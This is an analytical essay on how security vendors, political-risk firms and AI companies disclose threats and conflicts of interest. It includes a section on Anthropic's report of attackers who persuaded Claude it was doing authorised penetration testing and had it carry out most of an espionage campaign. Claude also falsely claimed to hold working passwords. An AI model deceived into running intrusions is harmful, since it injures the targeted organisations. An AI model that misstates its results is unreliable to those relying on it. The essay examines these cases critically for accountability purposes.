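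In March, Palo Alto's Unit 42 still said with high confidence that "a Chinese threat actor" had spent years breaking into organisations across Asia. But it left open whether the hackers were criminals or spies, which makes it a much weaker accusation against Beijing. The sources' account is probably right, though it rests on two anonymous people and an unpublished draft.

On 6 August the Cyberspace Administration of China opened a review of Palo Alto Networks products sold in China. According to Xinhua's *China's cybersecurity regulator conducts review of Palo Alto Networks products* (2026), the stated aims are to protect critical infrastructure and national security. *Palo Alto Networks Faces China Cybersecurity Review Amid Rising Tech Tensions* (Paganini, 2026) notes that the regulator named no flaw, incident or timetable, and that the company said it could still serve its customers.

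There is little evidence that the review was punishment for the February report. It came six months later, and *China launches review of Palo Alto Networks* (Hess, 2026) places it amid tensions between China and the United States over technology supply chains and AI. China also reviewed the memory-chip maker Micron in 2023, and then restricted its sales, without any dispute over hacking reports. Palo Alto's executives may have hoped that vague wording would keep the company out of trouble. It did not, although nobody can know what Beijing would have done if the report had named China.

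### Does anyone need the name?

Palo Alto had reasonable grounds for caution. More than 70 people in China list the company as their employer on LinkedIn, and Chinese authorities could question or detain them. Thomas Rid, who studies the history of cyber attribution at Johns Hopkins University, told Reuters that firms with local staff have to consider whether naming a government puts them at risk.

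Defenders also got most of what they needed, since blocking an attack doesn't require knowing who is behind it. Unit 42 published the hackers' methods, along with 12 network addresses, 12 domain names and file fingerprints. It shared these indicators with other security firms before publication, notified the affected organisations and offered them help.

Palo Alto used to argue that naming the country behind an attack mattered. In *Attribution is Hard to Do*, a post on the company's blog, Howard (2015) gave the example of the attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea. Before the attack, a film studio would have spent almost nothing on defending itself against a foreign state. Knowing who was responsible gave Sony Pictures and the rest of the entertainment industry reason to move money to that risk. Howard accepted that attribution is never certain but thought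 an imperfect judgement was still worth having. The same reasoning applies to the 37 countries. If a country negotiating with a trade ministry has stolen its files, the ministry should change its negotiating plans, but it won't know to do so if it knows only that the thief is in Asia.

Palo Alto could have met that need privately by telling each government whom it suspected, though it is not publicly known whether it did. But a private warning doesn't help voters, journalists or firms in countries the group hasn't yet attacked. The Strategist's *If we can't name China's cyberattacks, we lose trust in ourselves*, an Australian commentary, accepts that staff safety and market access are legitimate concerns, but argues that public naming informs citizens and makes it harder for a government to deny what it did. It contrasts Palo Alto with Google, which said at about the same time that China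 runs more cyber campaigns than any other country.

The commentary proposes that Australia, Britain and the United States bar companies that operate in China from some joint defence technology work. That would give vendors a commercial reason to avoid depending on China, but it would also make them more dependent on Western governments and give them more reason to overlook those governments' own hacking.

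The strongest reason to tolerate Palo Alto's caution is that other firms can supply the name, as SentinelOne did. This works only when another firm has its own evidence and less to lose in the country concerned. There is no such check on what an AI company says about its own usage logs.

### Researchers without customers

Citizen Lab has no customers or foreign sales to protect. On 1 October 2018 it reported that Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident and student in Canada who ran a satirical YouTube channel. It linked the spyware's operator to the Saudi government. The next day Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, who had been planning a social media campaign with Abdulaziz over WhatsApp. Citizen Lab found the infection because it was already studying abuses of NSO's software. Few vendors would have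 had a commercial reason to examine Abdulaziz's phone.

Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that Citizen Lab also has a selection bias. It looks for attacks on civil society, so its reports can't show how common those attacks are compared with attacks on banks. It also has far less money than the vendors and can investigate only a small share of cases.

The 2020 study's funders are another influence. Six foundations supported it, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, all of which fund human rights causes. Deibert directs Citizen Lab, and all three case studies start from its reports. A centre that depends on such grants has reason to choose cases of political repression and to stress that the problem is large and neglected. The paper ends by urging foundations to take these threats seriously in their grant-making. Deibert and his co-authors declared no conflict of interest, but they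 published their data so that others could check the counts.

Foundations probably have less influence over the wording of any one report than a government that can close a vendor's offices. They mostly influence which subjects researchers choose. Vendors cover rich targets and grant-funded researchers cover persecuted ones, but neither would probably be interested in a gang that steals clinic workers' wages with a few well-written emails.

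## How do political-risk firms handle conflicts of interest and secrecy?

Political-risk firms sell warnings about governments much as security vendors sell warnings about hackers. A mining company might want to know how likely a coup is in a country where it plans to dig, and a bank might want an election forecast. The firms supply written forecasts and private briefings, and some investigate people, such as a client's potential business partner who has ties to a ruling family. Their clients are mainly large companies, banks, investment funds and governments.

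Clients pay for confidentiality as well as analysis. A forecast is worth less in a negotiation once the other side has read it, and even requesting one can reveal a client's plans. If rivals hear that a mining company has commissioned a study of a country's licensing officials, they can guess where it means to bid. One firm told the US Government Accountability Office that some clients' contracts forbid it to disclose that it works for them (*Political Intelligence*, 2013). These clauses restrict the seller, unlike the redistribution clauses in security vendors' contracts, which restrict the buyer.

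Secret client lists make conflicts of interest hard to detect. Suppose two mining companies bid for the same licence and hire the same political-risk firm, which could then use what it learns from one to help the other. Firms usually guard against this with a conflict check, searching their client lists for clashing interests before they accept new work. If a firm finds a clash, it can turn the work down, ask both clients for consent, or assign separate teams that can't see each other's files. Neither mining company can easily verify that the firm did any of this.

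### Advice and political intelligence

Political-risk advice can rest entirely on public documents and an analyst's judgement, whereas political intelligence comes from officials. The US Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 made clear that insider-trading rules apply to members of Congress and their staff. It defines political intelligence as information that someone gets by communicating directly with a member of Congress, or an employee of Congress or the executive branch, and sells to a client known to intend to use it for investment decisions.

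A consultant who reads Medicare's published rules and tells a hedge fund to expect a cut is selling advice. If the consultant phones a Medicare official and sells the fund what the official says, the consultant is selling political intelligence. A firm can do both, often in the same document.

Selling political intelligence is legal in itself. The STOCK Act defines political intelligence to include public and trivial information as well as secrets, and GAO found no law or ethics rule written specifically for the trade. Insider-trading law applies if the information is nonpublic and material (a reasonable investor would think it important) and somebody breached a duty by disclosing it. The official, the seller and the investor could then all be liable.

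### What GAO could and could not find out

The STOCK Act also required GAO to study the role of political intelligence in financial markets. GAO approached 47 organisations and experts, and 13 declined or did not reply. It interviewed the other 34, which were eight political-intelligence firms, eight advocacy groups, five trade associations representing investors, four law firms that gather political intelligence, three legal experts, three regulators, a financial firm, an academic and a media organisation. GAO warned that their answers may not reflect the views of firms that don't publicly identify themselves as part of the industry.

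GAO could not determine how much political intelligence is sold. Seven of the eight firms and all four law firms said they bundle it with research and opinion. Most charge a retainer, an hourly rate or a flat fee, so individual tips have no separate price, and six of the eight don't track these sales. Five of the eight said they don't know whether or how clients use the information. Mother Jones (2013) cites an estimate that the industry was worth $402 million in 2009, but GAO's findings make any figure doubtful.

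According to GAO, the market value of government information depends on materiality and timing, so a tip is worth most when it would move a share price and few people have heard it. In November 2005 the Senate majority leader announced a vote on a bill that would have relieved a small group of companies of expensive asbestos claims. Trading in their shares had risen the day before. The Securities and Exchange Commission took no action, and the bill did not pass.

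GAO contrasts this with a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The chemist used confidential information from work to trade ahead of at least 28 announcements, made or avoided losing $3.7 million, and went to prison for five years. Such a case is easier to prove when the person with access also makes the trades. If information passes from an official to a consultant to a fund, investigators have to reconstruct who said what, and whether it was already public at the time.

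GAO also considered whether Congress should make firms disclose their political-intelligence work. SEC officials said disclosure would help them link people to suspicious trades, and suggested that filings include the dates of contacts with government officials. Three of the eight advocacy groups said disclosure could reveal the sources and buyers of political intelligence. Disclosure would do little for ordinary investors unless filings appeared almost immediately.

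Some objections were about definitions. Five interviewees could not tell whether an official's remarks at a town hall meeting would count as direct communication. Seventeen thought a law might have to exempt the media, but some political-intelligence firms said that journalists ask officials the same questions. Twenty-one expected officials, journalists and firms to become more reluctant to talk. Sixteen expected challenges on free-speech grounds and 13 expected challenges based on lawyers' duty of confidentiality, although the existing lobbying law requires lawyers who lobby to name their clients. Seven predicted that firms would relabel their work to avoid registering.

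Eighteen of the 34 interviewees sold political intelligence or represented investors who might buy it, so the counts partly reflect the interests of those a law would have affected. GAO made no recommendation.

### Congress never passed a registration rule

Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Louise Slaughter had tried to include a registration rule in the STOCK Act. According to Mother Jones, hedge funds that wanted to stay anonymous lobbied against it, and the two legislators had to settle for the GAO study. When GAO published the study, Holman (2013) urged Congress to try again, in a statement for the consumer group Public Citizen titled *Time to Open the Books on the Political Intelligence Industry*.

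Grassley and Slaughter proposed new bills in March 2016. According to State and Federal Communications (2016), Slaughter's bill would have put political-intelligence professionals under the same rules as lobbyists but exempted the media. Slaughter proposed another bill in June 2017, and the last action ProPublica lists for it is a referral to a House subcommittee that July. No registration rule appears to have become law since.

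In April 2026 the Senate barred senators and their staff from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prediction Markets Legislation in the 119th Congress*. A ban like this doesn't reveal to the public who pays for information from officials.

### Height Securities' early alert

A test of the existing rules came on 1 April 2013, three days before GAO published its study. The Medicare agency was due to announce that day what it would pay private insurers the following year. In February it had proposed terms that would have cut certain payments by 2.3%. The federal judge Gardephe (2015), in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. The Committee on Ways and Means*, used the SEC's evidence to describe what happened next. At 3:11 pm a lobbyist at the law firm Greenberg Traurig emailed an analyst at Height Securities, an investment-research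 firm, that "very credible sources" expected more generous terms. At 3:40 pm Height told nearly 200 clients that a deal would protect the rates, and recommended insurers' shares. Shares in Humana, a large insurer, rose about 7% within 12 minutes.

The agency announced a 3.5% increase at 4:15 pm, after the stock market had closed. Height's clients knew the main point 35 minutes before the public and had 20 minutes to trade on it before the market closed. A letter from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office (2013), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported $662.8 million of trading in the affected companies in those final minutes.

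The emails and their timing are documented, but the original source has not been proved. The SEC alleged that Brian Sutter, a senior health aide on the House Ways and Means Committee, may have been a source. The lobbyist said they had discussed the announcement by phone at about 3:00 pm, but Sutter told investigators he didn't recall doing so. Because the SEC was investigating under the ban on insider trading, it had to find a breach of duty. Sutter and the committee refused its subpoenas, partly by arguing that the US Constitution protects legislative work. Judge Gardephe ordered them to comply in part. A year later, according to JURIST's *US House committee agrees to release information for SEC insider trading investigation* (2016), the two sides agreed on a procedure for the SEC to review the documents. No charges over the alert appear to have followed.

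Greenberg Traurig also had a conflict of interest, because Humana and Height were both its clients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Humana, Lobbyists Cut Ties With Political Intelligence Firm* reports that both ended the relationship after the alert. The law firm conceded that lobbying services for a political-intelligence business may lead to "misunderstanding and unintended use". A check only for clients with opposing interests would have missed this problem, because Humana and the investors who bought its shares all gained from the same news.

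### Stratfor's planned fund

Stratfor, a Texas firm that sells geopolitical analysis, considered trading on its own forecasts, if emails that WikiLeaks released in February 2012 are genuine. In one, quoted by Fortune (2012), Stratfor's founder George Friedman apparently described a fund called StratCap that would use the firm's analysis to trade in "government bonds, currencies and the like". According to International Business Times' *The WikiLeaks GiFiles*, the emails show that Shea Morenz, a managing director at Goldman Sachs, invested more than $4 million and joined Stratfor's board.

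*Shea Morenz, CEO & President*, a biography on the website of his own company, Morenz Group, confirms that he joined Stratfor in 2011 and later ran it. The evidence about the fund is less certain. Fortune noted at the time that nobody had confirmed the emails were authentic, and eWeek cautioned that some might be out of context. The emails describe a plan but don't prove that the fund ever traded.

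A fund like this would compete with the firm's customers. If Stratfor's analysts concluded that a country was about to default, subscribers would want to know at once, but the fund would profit by selling that country's bonds first. If the fund couldn't sell them quickly, the analysts would have a reason to sound reassuring. According to the email that Fortune quotes, Stratfor had also advised other hedge funds, which would have become its rivals.

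The public knew nothing of Stratfor's plan to trade on its own analysis until the leak, and it is unclear what subscribers knew. Insider-trading law would not have stopped the trading unless the analysis relied on material secrets that somebody had disclosed in breach of a duty. The STOCK Act did not yet exist, and its definition of political intelligence covers only information from American officials.

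### Do the safeguards work?

Six of the eight political-intelligence firms that GAO interviewed, and one of the four law firms, said they had policies to avoid knowingly selling material nonpublic information. Marwood Group Research, which sold health-policy analysis to hedge funds, had such a policy in 2010. Its staff were to stop using any information they suspected was inside information and tell the compliance officer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Marwood Group Research, LLC* (2015), an order based on facts that Marwood admitted, found that staff reported no such cases that year.

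That summer the Medicare agency opened a review of whether to pay for Provenge, a prostate-cancer treatment, and the maker's shares fell sharply. A Marwood analyst who used to work at the agency phoned a former colleague there, then emailed Marwood's managers and sales staff that the colleague had returned no one else's call. The analyst asked them to be careful with clients, because a leak would end the analyst's access. The next day Marwood sent hundreds of clients a note predicting that Medicare would keep paying for Provenge's approved use. In September a consultant and former senior FDA official told Marwood about a safety debate inside the FDA over a diabetes drug, and Marwood told its clients.

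Separating the teams didn't solve the problem either. Marwood's analysts worked in Washington and its account representatives in New York, but the representatives helped draft the research they sold. The compliance department reviewed notes before publication, but the rules didn't require anyone to tell it where the information came from.

Marwood paid $375,000 and hired an independent compliance consultant to settle with the SEC, which had charged it with having inadequate safeguards. The charge required no proof of insider trading, and the SEC found only a substantial risk that the information was material and nonpublic. Klotz, Gray and colleagues (2015) suggest in *SEC Reaches Settlement With Political Intelligence Firm* that the SEC may have been unable to show that an official breached a duty in exchange for a personal benefit. The rules the SEC used apply to stockbrokers and investment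 advisers, and Marwood was registered as both. A consultancy that only writes reports may not be bound by them.

Buyers' checks can also fail. The hedge-fund adviser Deerfield reviewed research firms' policies only when it first hired them, then relied on its own staff to report problems. The SEC's *Hedge Fund Adviser Charged for Inadequate Controls to Prevent Insider Trading* (2017) says that a political-intelligence analyst wrote to Deerfield that they had "heard from a reliable cms source", meaning someone at the Medicare agency. According to the SEC, Deerfield's funds made more than $3.9 million from the analyst's inside information. Deerfield agreed to pay more than $4.6 million without admitting or denying the findings.

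Prosecutors had less success with the individuals involved. A jury convicted a Medicare employee, the consultant David Blaszczak and two Deerfield partners of fraud and of misappropriating government property, but acquitted them of one form of securities fraud. The government later conceded that the leaked plans did not count as "property" under the laws it had used. In *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022), the Second Circuit appeals court sent most of the counts back for dismissal and overturned the remaining conspiracy convictions.

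Enforcement cases can't show how often safeguards fail, because there is no public record when a compliance officer stops a note from going out. But Marwood and Deerfield had the same weakness. Both relied on the staff who wanted to use the information to decide whether it was safe to use. Neither case shows how well checks for conflicts between clients work, and outsiders will struggle to find out while client lists stay secret.

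### What carries over to AI

An AI company's findings can also be worth money to investors who hear them first. Suppose the company learns from its usage logs that a gang has broken into a publicly traded payroll provider, and it tells its largest customers a day before everyone else. A fund among those customers could sell its shares in the provider before the news affects the price. Even if the company didn't mean to sell market tips, early briefings would be worth more to the fund than the published report.

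Outsiders would also have trouble finding out who had attended. In a speech released by his office (2013), Sen. Chuck Grassley complained that the Medicare agency could not say how many meetings its staff were holding, or with whom, because it kept no record. An AI company could avoid this by logging who received each finding and when. The log needn't be public, since an auditor could use it to check whether a paying customer heard before a victim did. Marwood's experience suggests that staff who sell access should not decide who hears first.

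The case for telling everybody at the same moment applies less well to threat intelligence. Early news about Medicare rates lets one investor profit at another's expense, but a clinic that hears early about a fake payroll page takes nothing from other clinics. It may also be best to warn the people who can remove the page before publishing anything the gang could read.

The law also differs, because insider-trading cases like these depend on officials' duties to the government and the public, whereas an AI company's staff handle evidence that belongs to their employer. The government made its concession in the Blaszczak case partly because the leaked plans had no economic value to the agency. An AI company could sell its findings, so prosecutors might find it easier to treat a leak of them as theft. Whether the company must warn the police or a victim is a separate question.

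Medicare's decision became public 35 minutes after Height's alert, as the agency had planned. An AI company's findings about misuse often have no announcement date, so the customers at a private briefing may remain the only outsiders who know about them.

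## How much do AI companies reveal about the misuse they see?

AI companies keep most of what they learn about misuse of their models private, but the largest developers publish some of it for free. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all release reports on people who used their models to hack, defraud or spread propaganda. Google also sells threat intelligence, so it has to decide what to give away and what to keep for subscribers.

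### One case from detection to publication

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a web page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Anthropic took all six in response to the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025.

Anthropic finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools and enforcement staff, tips from partners, and public sources. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic noticed that campaign in mid-September 2025. When a company first detects misuse, outsiders know about the case only if they supplied the tip. For example, OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam ring after a lead from WhatsApp, according to its report *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

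Investigators then work out what the user was doing and how. Over about ten days, Anthropic established that the attackers had broken into a handful of the roughly 30 organisations they targeted, which included technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. They had persuaded Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm test its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six decision points in each attack. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it made things up, claiming to have passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries.

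Anthropic attributes a case only "where the evidence allows". In this case, it concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, was responsible. It published that conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

To disrupt the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, so the attackers were among the first outsiders to learn that they had been detected. The six steps don't mention victims, but Anthropic said that in this case it notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities during its investigation.

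Anthropic uses the misuse it finds to improve its safeguards, mainly the classifiers that flag harmful requests. After studying 832 banned accounts, for example, it updated its classifiers to catch the users it considered most dangerous. Anthropic publicly describes such changes only in outline. More detail would help attackers avoid the classifiers, but without it nobody outside the company can tell whether the changes work.

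Anthropic shares information about misuse as the last step of its response, "when relevant", and it decides what is relevant. It may tell governments and partner companies privately. It told the public about the GTG-1002 campaign on 13 November, about two months after noticing it.

### Complaints about the evidence

Many security researchers were unimpressed by Anthropic's report, mainly because the company had published nothing they could check. CyberScoop quoted the British researcher Kevin Beaumont, who complained that the report contained no indicators and that the attackers' techniques were "all off-the-shelf things". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant known as Kostas T, who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Another researcher, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

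With indicators, other organisations could have searched their own records for the same intruders, which mattered because Anthropic could see only the attacks that ran through Claude. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes this point and says that the best incident reports normally include such evidence. Independent researchers could also have tested the attribution by comparing the indicators with those of known Chinese groups.

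Beaumont's remark about off-the-shelf techniques partly weakens the complaint about missing indicators. If existing security products already catch these tools, defenders lost less by not having a list of traces. Anthropic had itself said that the group relied mostly on freely available tools, and that the new element was the model chaining them together with little supervision. Only the logs, not a list of web addresses, could confirm or refute that claim. Publishing the logs would have exposed the victims and given other attackers a method to copy, but a trusted outsider could have inspected them privately.

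Experts also disagreed about how autonomous the attack was, as Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports. News coverage such as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) repeated the claim that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but that figure depends on what counts as a unit of work. If Claude sends a thousand requests to map a network and a person then decides which database to steal, Claude has taken 99.9% of the actions even though the person made the most important decision. Anthropic also corrected its announcement, which first said the attack made thousands of requests per second. It now says thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". An outside reviewer with access to the logs might have caught the error before publication.

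Anthropic has since addressed part of the criticism. Its 2026 study of banned accounts classified the group's methods, and its September 2026 misuse report lists indicators for at least one other state-linked group. The attribution of the 2025 campaign to China is still based mainly on Anthropic's own claim.

### What the three companies publish

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. It covers cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, provides a rough count of the groups in the report.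 Its page on *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) links 37 of Anthropic's group names to the September report, but omits at least one group that the report describes at length.

OpenAI publishes shorter reports more often. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) collected several case studies, but most of OpenAI's later reports cover one or two operations. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) was followed in October by *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. These reports can be very detailed. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, recounts OpenAI's finding that the Russian operators had hired people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

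Google's threat-intelligence group, GTIG, publishes a tracker roughly every three months, with editions in November 2025 and in February, May, September and November 2026. The February edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), names seven hacking groups that used Gemini, Google's AI model, and describes what each did with it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | March, August and November 2025, then September 2026 | Every month or two since mid-2026 | About every three months |
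| Cases | At least 38 named groups in September 2026 | One or two operations in most recent reports | Seven named hacking groups using Gemini in February 2026 |
| Indicators | None in November 2025, some in September 2026 | No technical ones in June 2026 | Free to registered users |
| Basis for attribution | Behaviour on Claude, compared with public reports on known groups | Language, vocabulary and overlap with other firms' findings | Groups that Google already tracks in its own investigations |
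| Totals or examples | Chosen examples, plus a study of 832 banned accounts | Chosen examples, plus a count of networks up to October 2025 | Chosen examples |

Anthropic left ten months between its last two reports, which is a long time for defenders to wait. The longest hacking case in the September report concerns a Russian espionage group that attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. To reach some of its targets, the group broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi and redirected guests to pages that installed spyware. Microsoft described this method publicly in July 2026, and Anthropic did so two months later. Anthropic may have warned Microsoft and others in the meantime, since it says it shared intelligence with industry partners where appropriate. A hotel chain that was not one of those partners would have had to learn about the method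 from Microsoft.

The AI companies' attributions also depend on security vendors. Anthropic linked the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known espionage group, because its behaviour matched what others had published. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of groups the vendors Proofpoint and Volexity had written about. In at least one case, somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages.

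Using vendors' reports for attribution is sensible, because usage logs alone rarely show who is typing. AI companies would therefore find attribution harder if vendors stopped publishing free reports. It also means that an AI company's attribution is not always independent. If Volexity got the country wrong, OpenAI could repeat the mistake, and readers might think the two reports confirmed each other.

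Readers can learn very little about trends in misuse from examples a company chooses. Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts for hacking one year and 5,000 the next, and each year describes its ten most interesting cases. Readers would not learn that bans had increased. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024, but a network could have anywhere from five accounts to five hundred.

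The study of 832 accounts comes closer to a useful measure, and Anthropic published some of its results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches. The study left out some of the accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking, so the total number banned for hacking would help show how representative the 832 were. That total would also rise as detection improved, but a company could report changes in its detection methods alongside it.

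### What companies gain from publishing

A company's misuse report can cover only the misuse it noticed, and the company has little reason to include cases it noticed late. Anthropic's September report does include some uncomfortable details. For example, a criminal linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to leak it, used one stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. But Anthropic chose which case to describe, so readers can't tell whether three weeks was unusually long.

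A report about a dangerous hacker can also advertise the model the hacker used, as Card charged. The 2025 announcement did say that Claude could run most of a spying campaign, but it also said that Claude invented passwords, which the company would probably have left out of an advertisement.

The September report says that, except in one case of copying, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and that strong safeguards protect those models against harmful hacking tasks. The safeguards may well be the reason. But Anthropic first released a Fable model for general use on 9 June 2026, when it announced *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so most hackers couldn't have used one for more than six of the nine months covered. Anthropic may also have missed some misuse.

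OpenAI's conflict of interest is clearest in its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). One group of accounts, probably run from China, used ChatGPT to write posts blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Another group criticised American tariffs. OpenAI linked it to accounts on X claiming that ChatGPT users' data had leaked, which OpenAI says was false. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads.

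OpenAI needs data centres, so it benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. It acknowledges that the operators were exploiting existing public worries about energy prices. It also argues, fairly, that the campaigns matter for what they reveal about Chinese intentions rather than for their effect. X appears to have independently suspended accounts in the network, which gives the findings some outside support. Still, a neutral organisation that chose cases by harm would probably not have given a whole report to posts that hardly anyone read.

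All three companies also use their threat reporting to complain about distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. Distillation without permission breaks the companies' terms of service and helps competitors. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a post about a distillation campaign in September 2026, and Anthropic made distillation one of the seven harm areas in its report. Google put it first in the February tracker and described one attempt that used more than 100,000 prompts, but acknowledged that distillation does not typically put ordinary users at risk. The public has some interest in the subject, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But the main victims are the companies themselves, and they give distillation as much prominence as crimes against other people.

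### Google's paid service

Google sells a subscription called Google Threat Intelligence, and the trackers include a box inviting readers to request a demonstration. The trackers also help promote Google's other security products. In its May tracker, Google described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Sixteen days later, *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary* (deSouza, 2026), written by the head of Google's security business, presented a new product as the answer to AI-powered attacks. In November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) promoted the same product alongside the latest tracker's findings.

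A company that sells protection has a reason to make threats sound new. In November 2025 Google announced "a new operational phase of AI abuse". Three months later it reported that it had not seen government-backed groups achieve "breakthrough capabilities" that would fundamentally change the threat. The same report also revealed that Xanthorox, a criminal tool advertised as a custom-built AI, was secretly running on several commercial models, including Gemini. Neither finding was likely to help Google's sales, so its analysts seem to have real independence, at least in some reports.

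Anyone can read the tracker for free, and those who register can also see a collection of the indicators behind it. Paying customers get tools for working with Google's much larger body of data. Government Executive's *Agentic threat intelligence with Gemini in Google Threat Intelligence*, a guide sponsored by Google and a partner company, advertises AI agents that plan and carry out investigations for the customer and write reports. It isn't publicly clear whether subscribers also see findings from Gemini's usage logs earlier or in more detail than the tracker's readers do. This is the most important question about Google's double role, because several vendors could find the same fake payroll page but only Google can see who asked Gemini to help write it.

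Combining an AI business with a security business helps defenders. In late 2025 a group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for particular people's email addresses and passwords. Shortly afterwards, Google's analysts saw the group send phishing emails to all the same accounts, in a campaign aimed at Ukraine and the defence sector. Anthropic or OpenAI might have seen the searches, and a security vendor might have seen the emails, but neither would easily have connected them. Google also draws on the work of Mandiant, the incident-response firm it owns.

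Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to sell threat intelligence. They publish some of their findings in free reports and share the rest privately with governments and selected companies. Both also have programmes that give chosen security firms early or privileged access to their models, but these programmes don't provide a feed of misuse findings.

Other firms sell AI-specific threat data or products built on it. KELA, a cybercrime intelligence company, monitors underground forums for its customers and has published figures on how often criminals there mention malicious AI tools. Lakera, a Swiss start-up that the security company Check Point agreed to buy in 2025, runs a public game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. It uses their attempts to improve the protective software it sells.

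Without access to the large AI companies' usage logs, such firms can offer only part of what those companies know.

### What the Paris Peace Forum found missing

The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit that brings governments, companies and charities together, examined how to make these reports more useful as a body of evidence. *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace*, its July 2026 white paper, argues that governments and AI companies have put much more effort into testing what models can do than into recording what attackers do with them. It also argues that policymakers now need to know how much AI adds to attackers' abilities and how much damage results, more than how often attackers use it.

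The evidence doesn't yet show how much AI companies reveal about the misuse they see, partly because there is no agreed standard for deciding when an incident involves AI. One vendor might count any attack whose emails look machine-written, while another counts only attacks in which a model ran commands. Their totals would not be comparable even if both were accurate.

The evidence is also scattered. AI developers usually can't tell whether an attack worked, while firms that protect networks and individual computers can't normally prove that AI was involved. According to the white paper, even combining all their records might not show whether AI made a phishing campaign more successful. A victim's staff have little reason to investigate the question while they are trying to stop an attack. The Forum therefore expects pooled evidence to be more useful for spotting trends than for proving AI's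 role in any one case.

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, also says in the white paper that AI is often just one part of a larger scam, so the useful question for police is how AI changed the scale and effect of the crime.

The Forum was trying to fill an evidence gap, but it had to rely on security vendors' numbers because there was little else to cite. It reports that AI-enabled operations rose by about 89% in 2025, a figure from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against them. There is no agreed definition of an AI-enabled operation, so the figure depends on how CrowdStrike defined one. The Forum also cites Palo Alto Networks' finding that attackers in the fastest intrusions took a median of 72 minutes to start stealing data, about four times faster than a year earlier. AI may be partly responsible, but the figure measures speed, not AI use.

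To improve matters, the Forum has started a coalition of AI companies, security firms, researchers, public agencies and charities. The coalition's main product is to be an annual AI-Cyber Threat Index, which the Forum planned to launch in November 2026. It would combine usage logs with traces of attacks on victims' systems, data on software flaws, monitoring of criminal forums, and anonymised records of harm, including to hospitals, local governments and charities. The Forum also plans to brief diplomats and officials, and to train governments with little expertise of their own.

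A shared vocabulary would be an improvement, and including poorly protected victims would help correct the vendors' focus on rich ones. The weakness is that the Forum plans to periodically synthesize only what partners already publish or choose to contribute, with each partner keeping control of its own records. If Anthropic contributes its most notable cases and OpenAI contributes the campaigns it finds most significant, the index will only summarize notable cases. Contributors would also include firms that sell security products, and the white paper quotes executives from several, including Google and Orange Cyberdefense.

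The Forum had a practical reason for this design, since companies would be less likely to join if they had to open their logs. It could still ask every AI company for the same few counts each year, using the same definitions. A company that refused would at least have to do so openly.

### The case for voluntary reports

Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem* gives the best-developed defence of the AI companies. Forrester, a technology research and advisory firm, accepts that the companies' misuse reports are marketing, meant to reassure nervous customers that the company noticed the misuse and stopped it. But it argues that the reports contain evidence nobody else could provide. Security vendors, by contrast, seldom say how attackers target them and often share details only under confidentiality agreements. AI companies that publish pressure others to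 do the same.

No law requires AI companies to publish most of what their misuse reports contain, and in the short term the alternative is probably no report rather than a better one. The reports also help people who can't pay for threat intelligence. A clinic can learn from them that good grammar no longer proves an email is genuine. Google's February tracker explains how attackers hide harmful instructions in shared chatbot conversations that appear to solve ordinary computer problems.

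Forrester is less convincing when it says that critics unfairly hold AI companies to the standards of the best security vendors. Google is a leading security vendor and already publishes indicators alongside its misuse findings. Anthropic included some in September 2026 after critics complained that they were missing, so it evidently could. An AI company that makes confident claims about a foreign government's hackers should expect people to ask for the same evidence they would ask of Mandiant or CrowdStrike.

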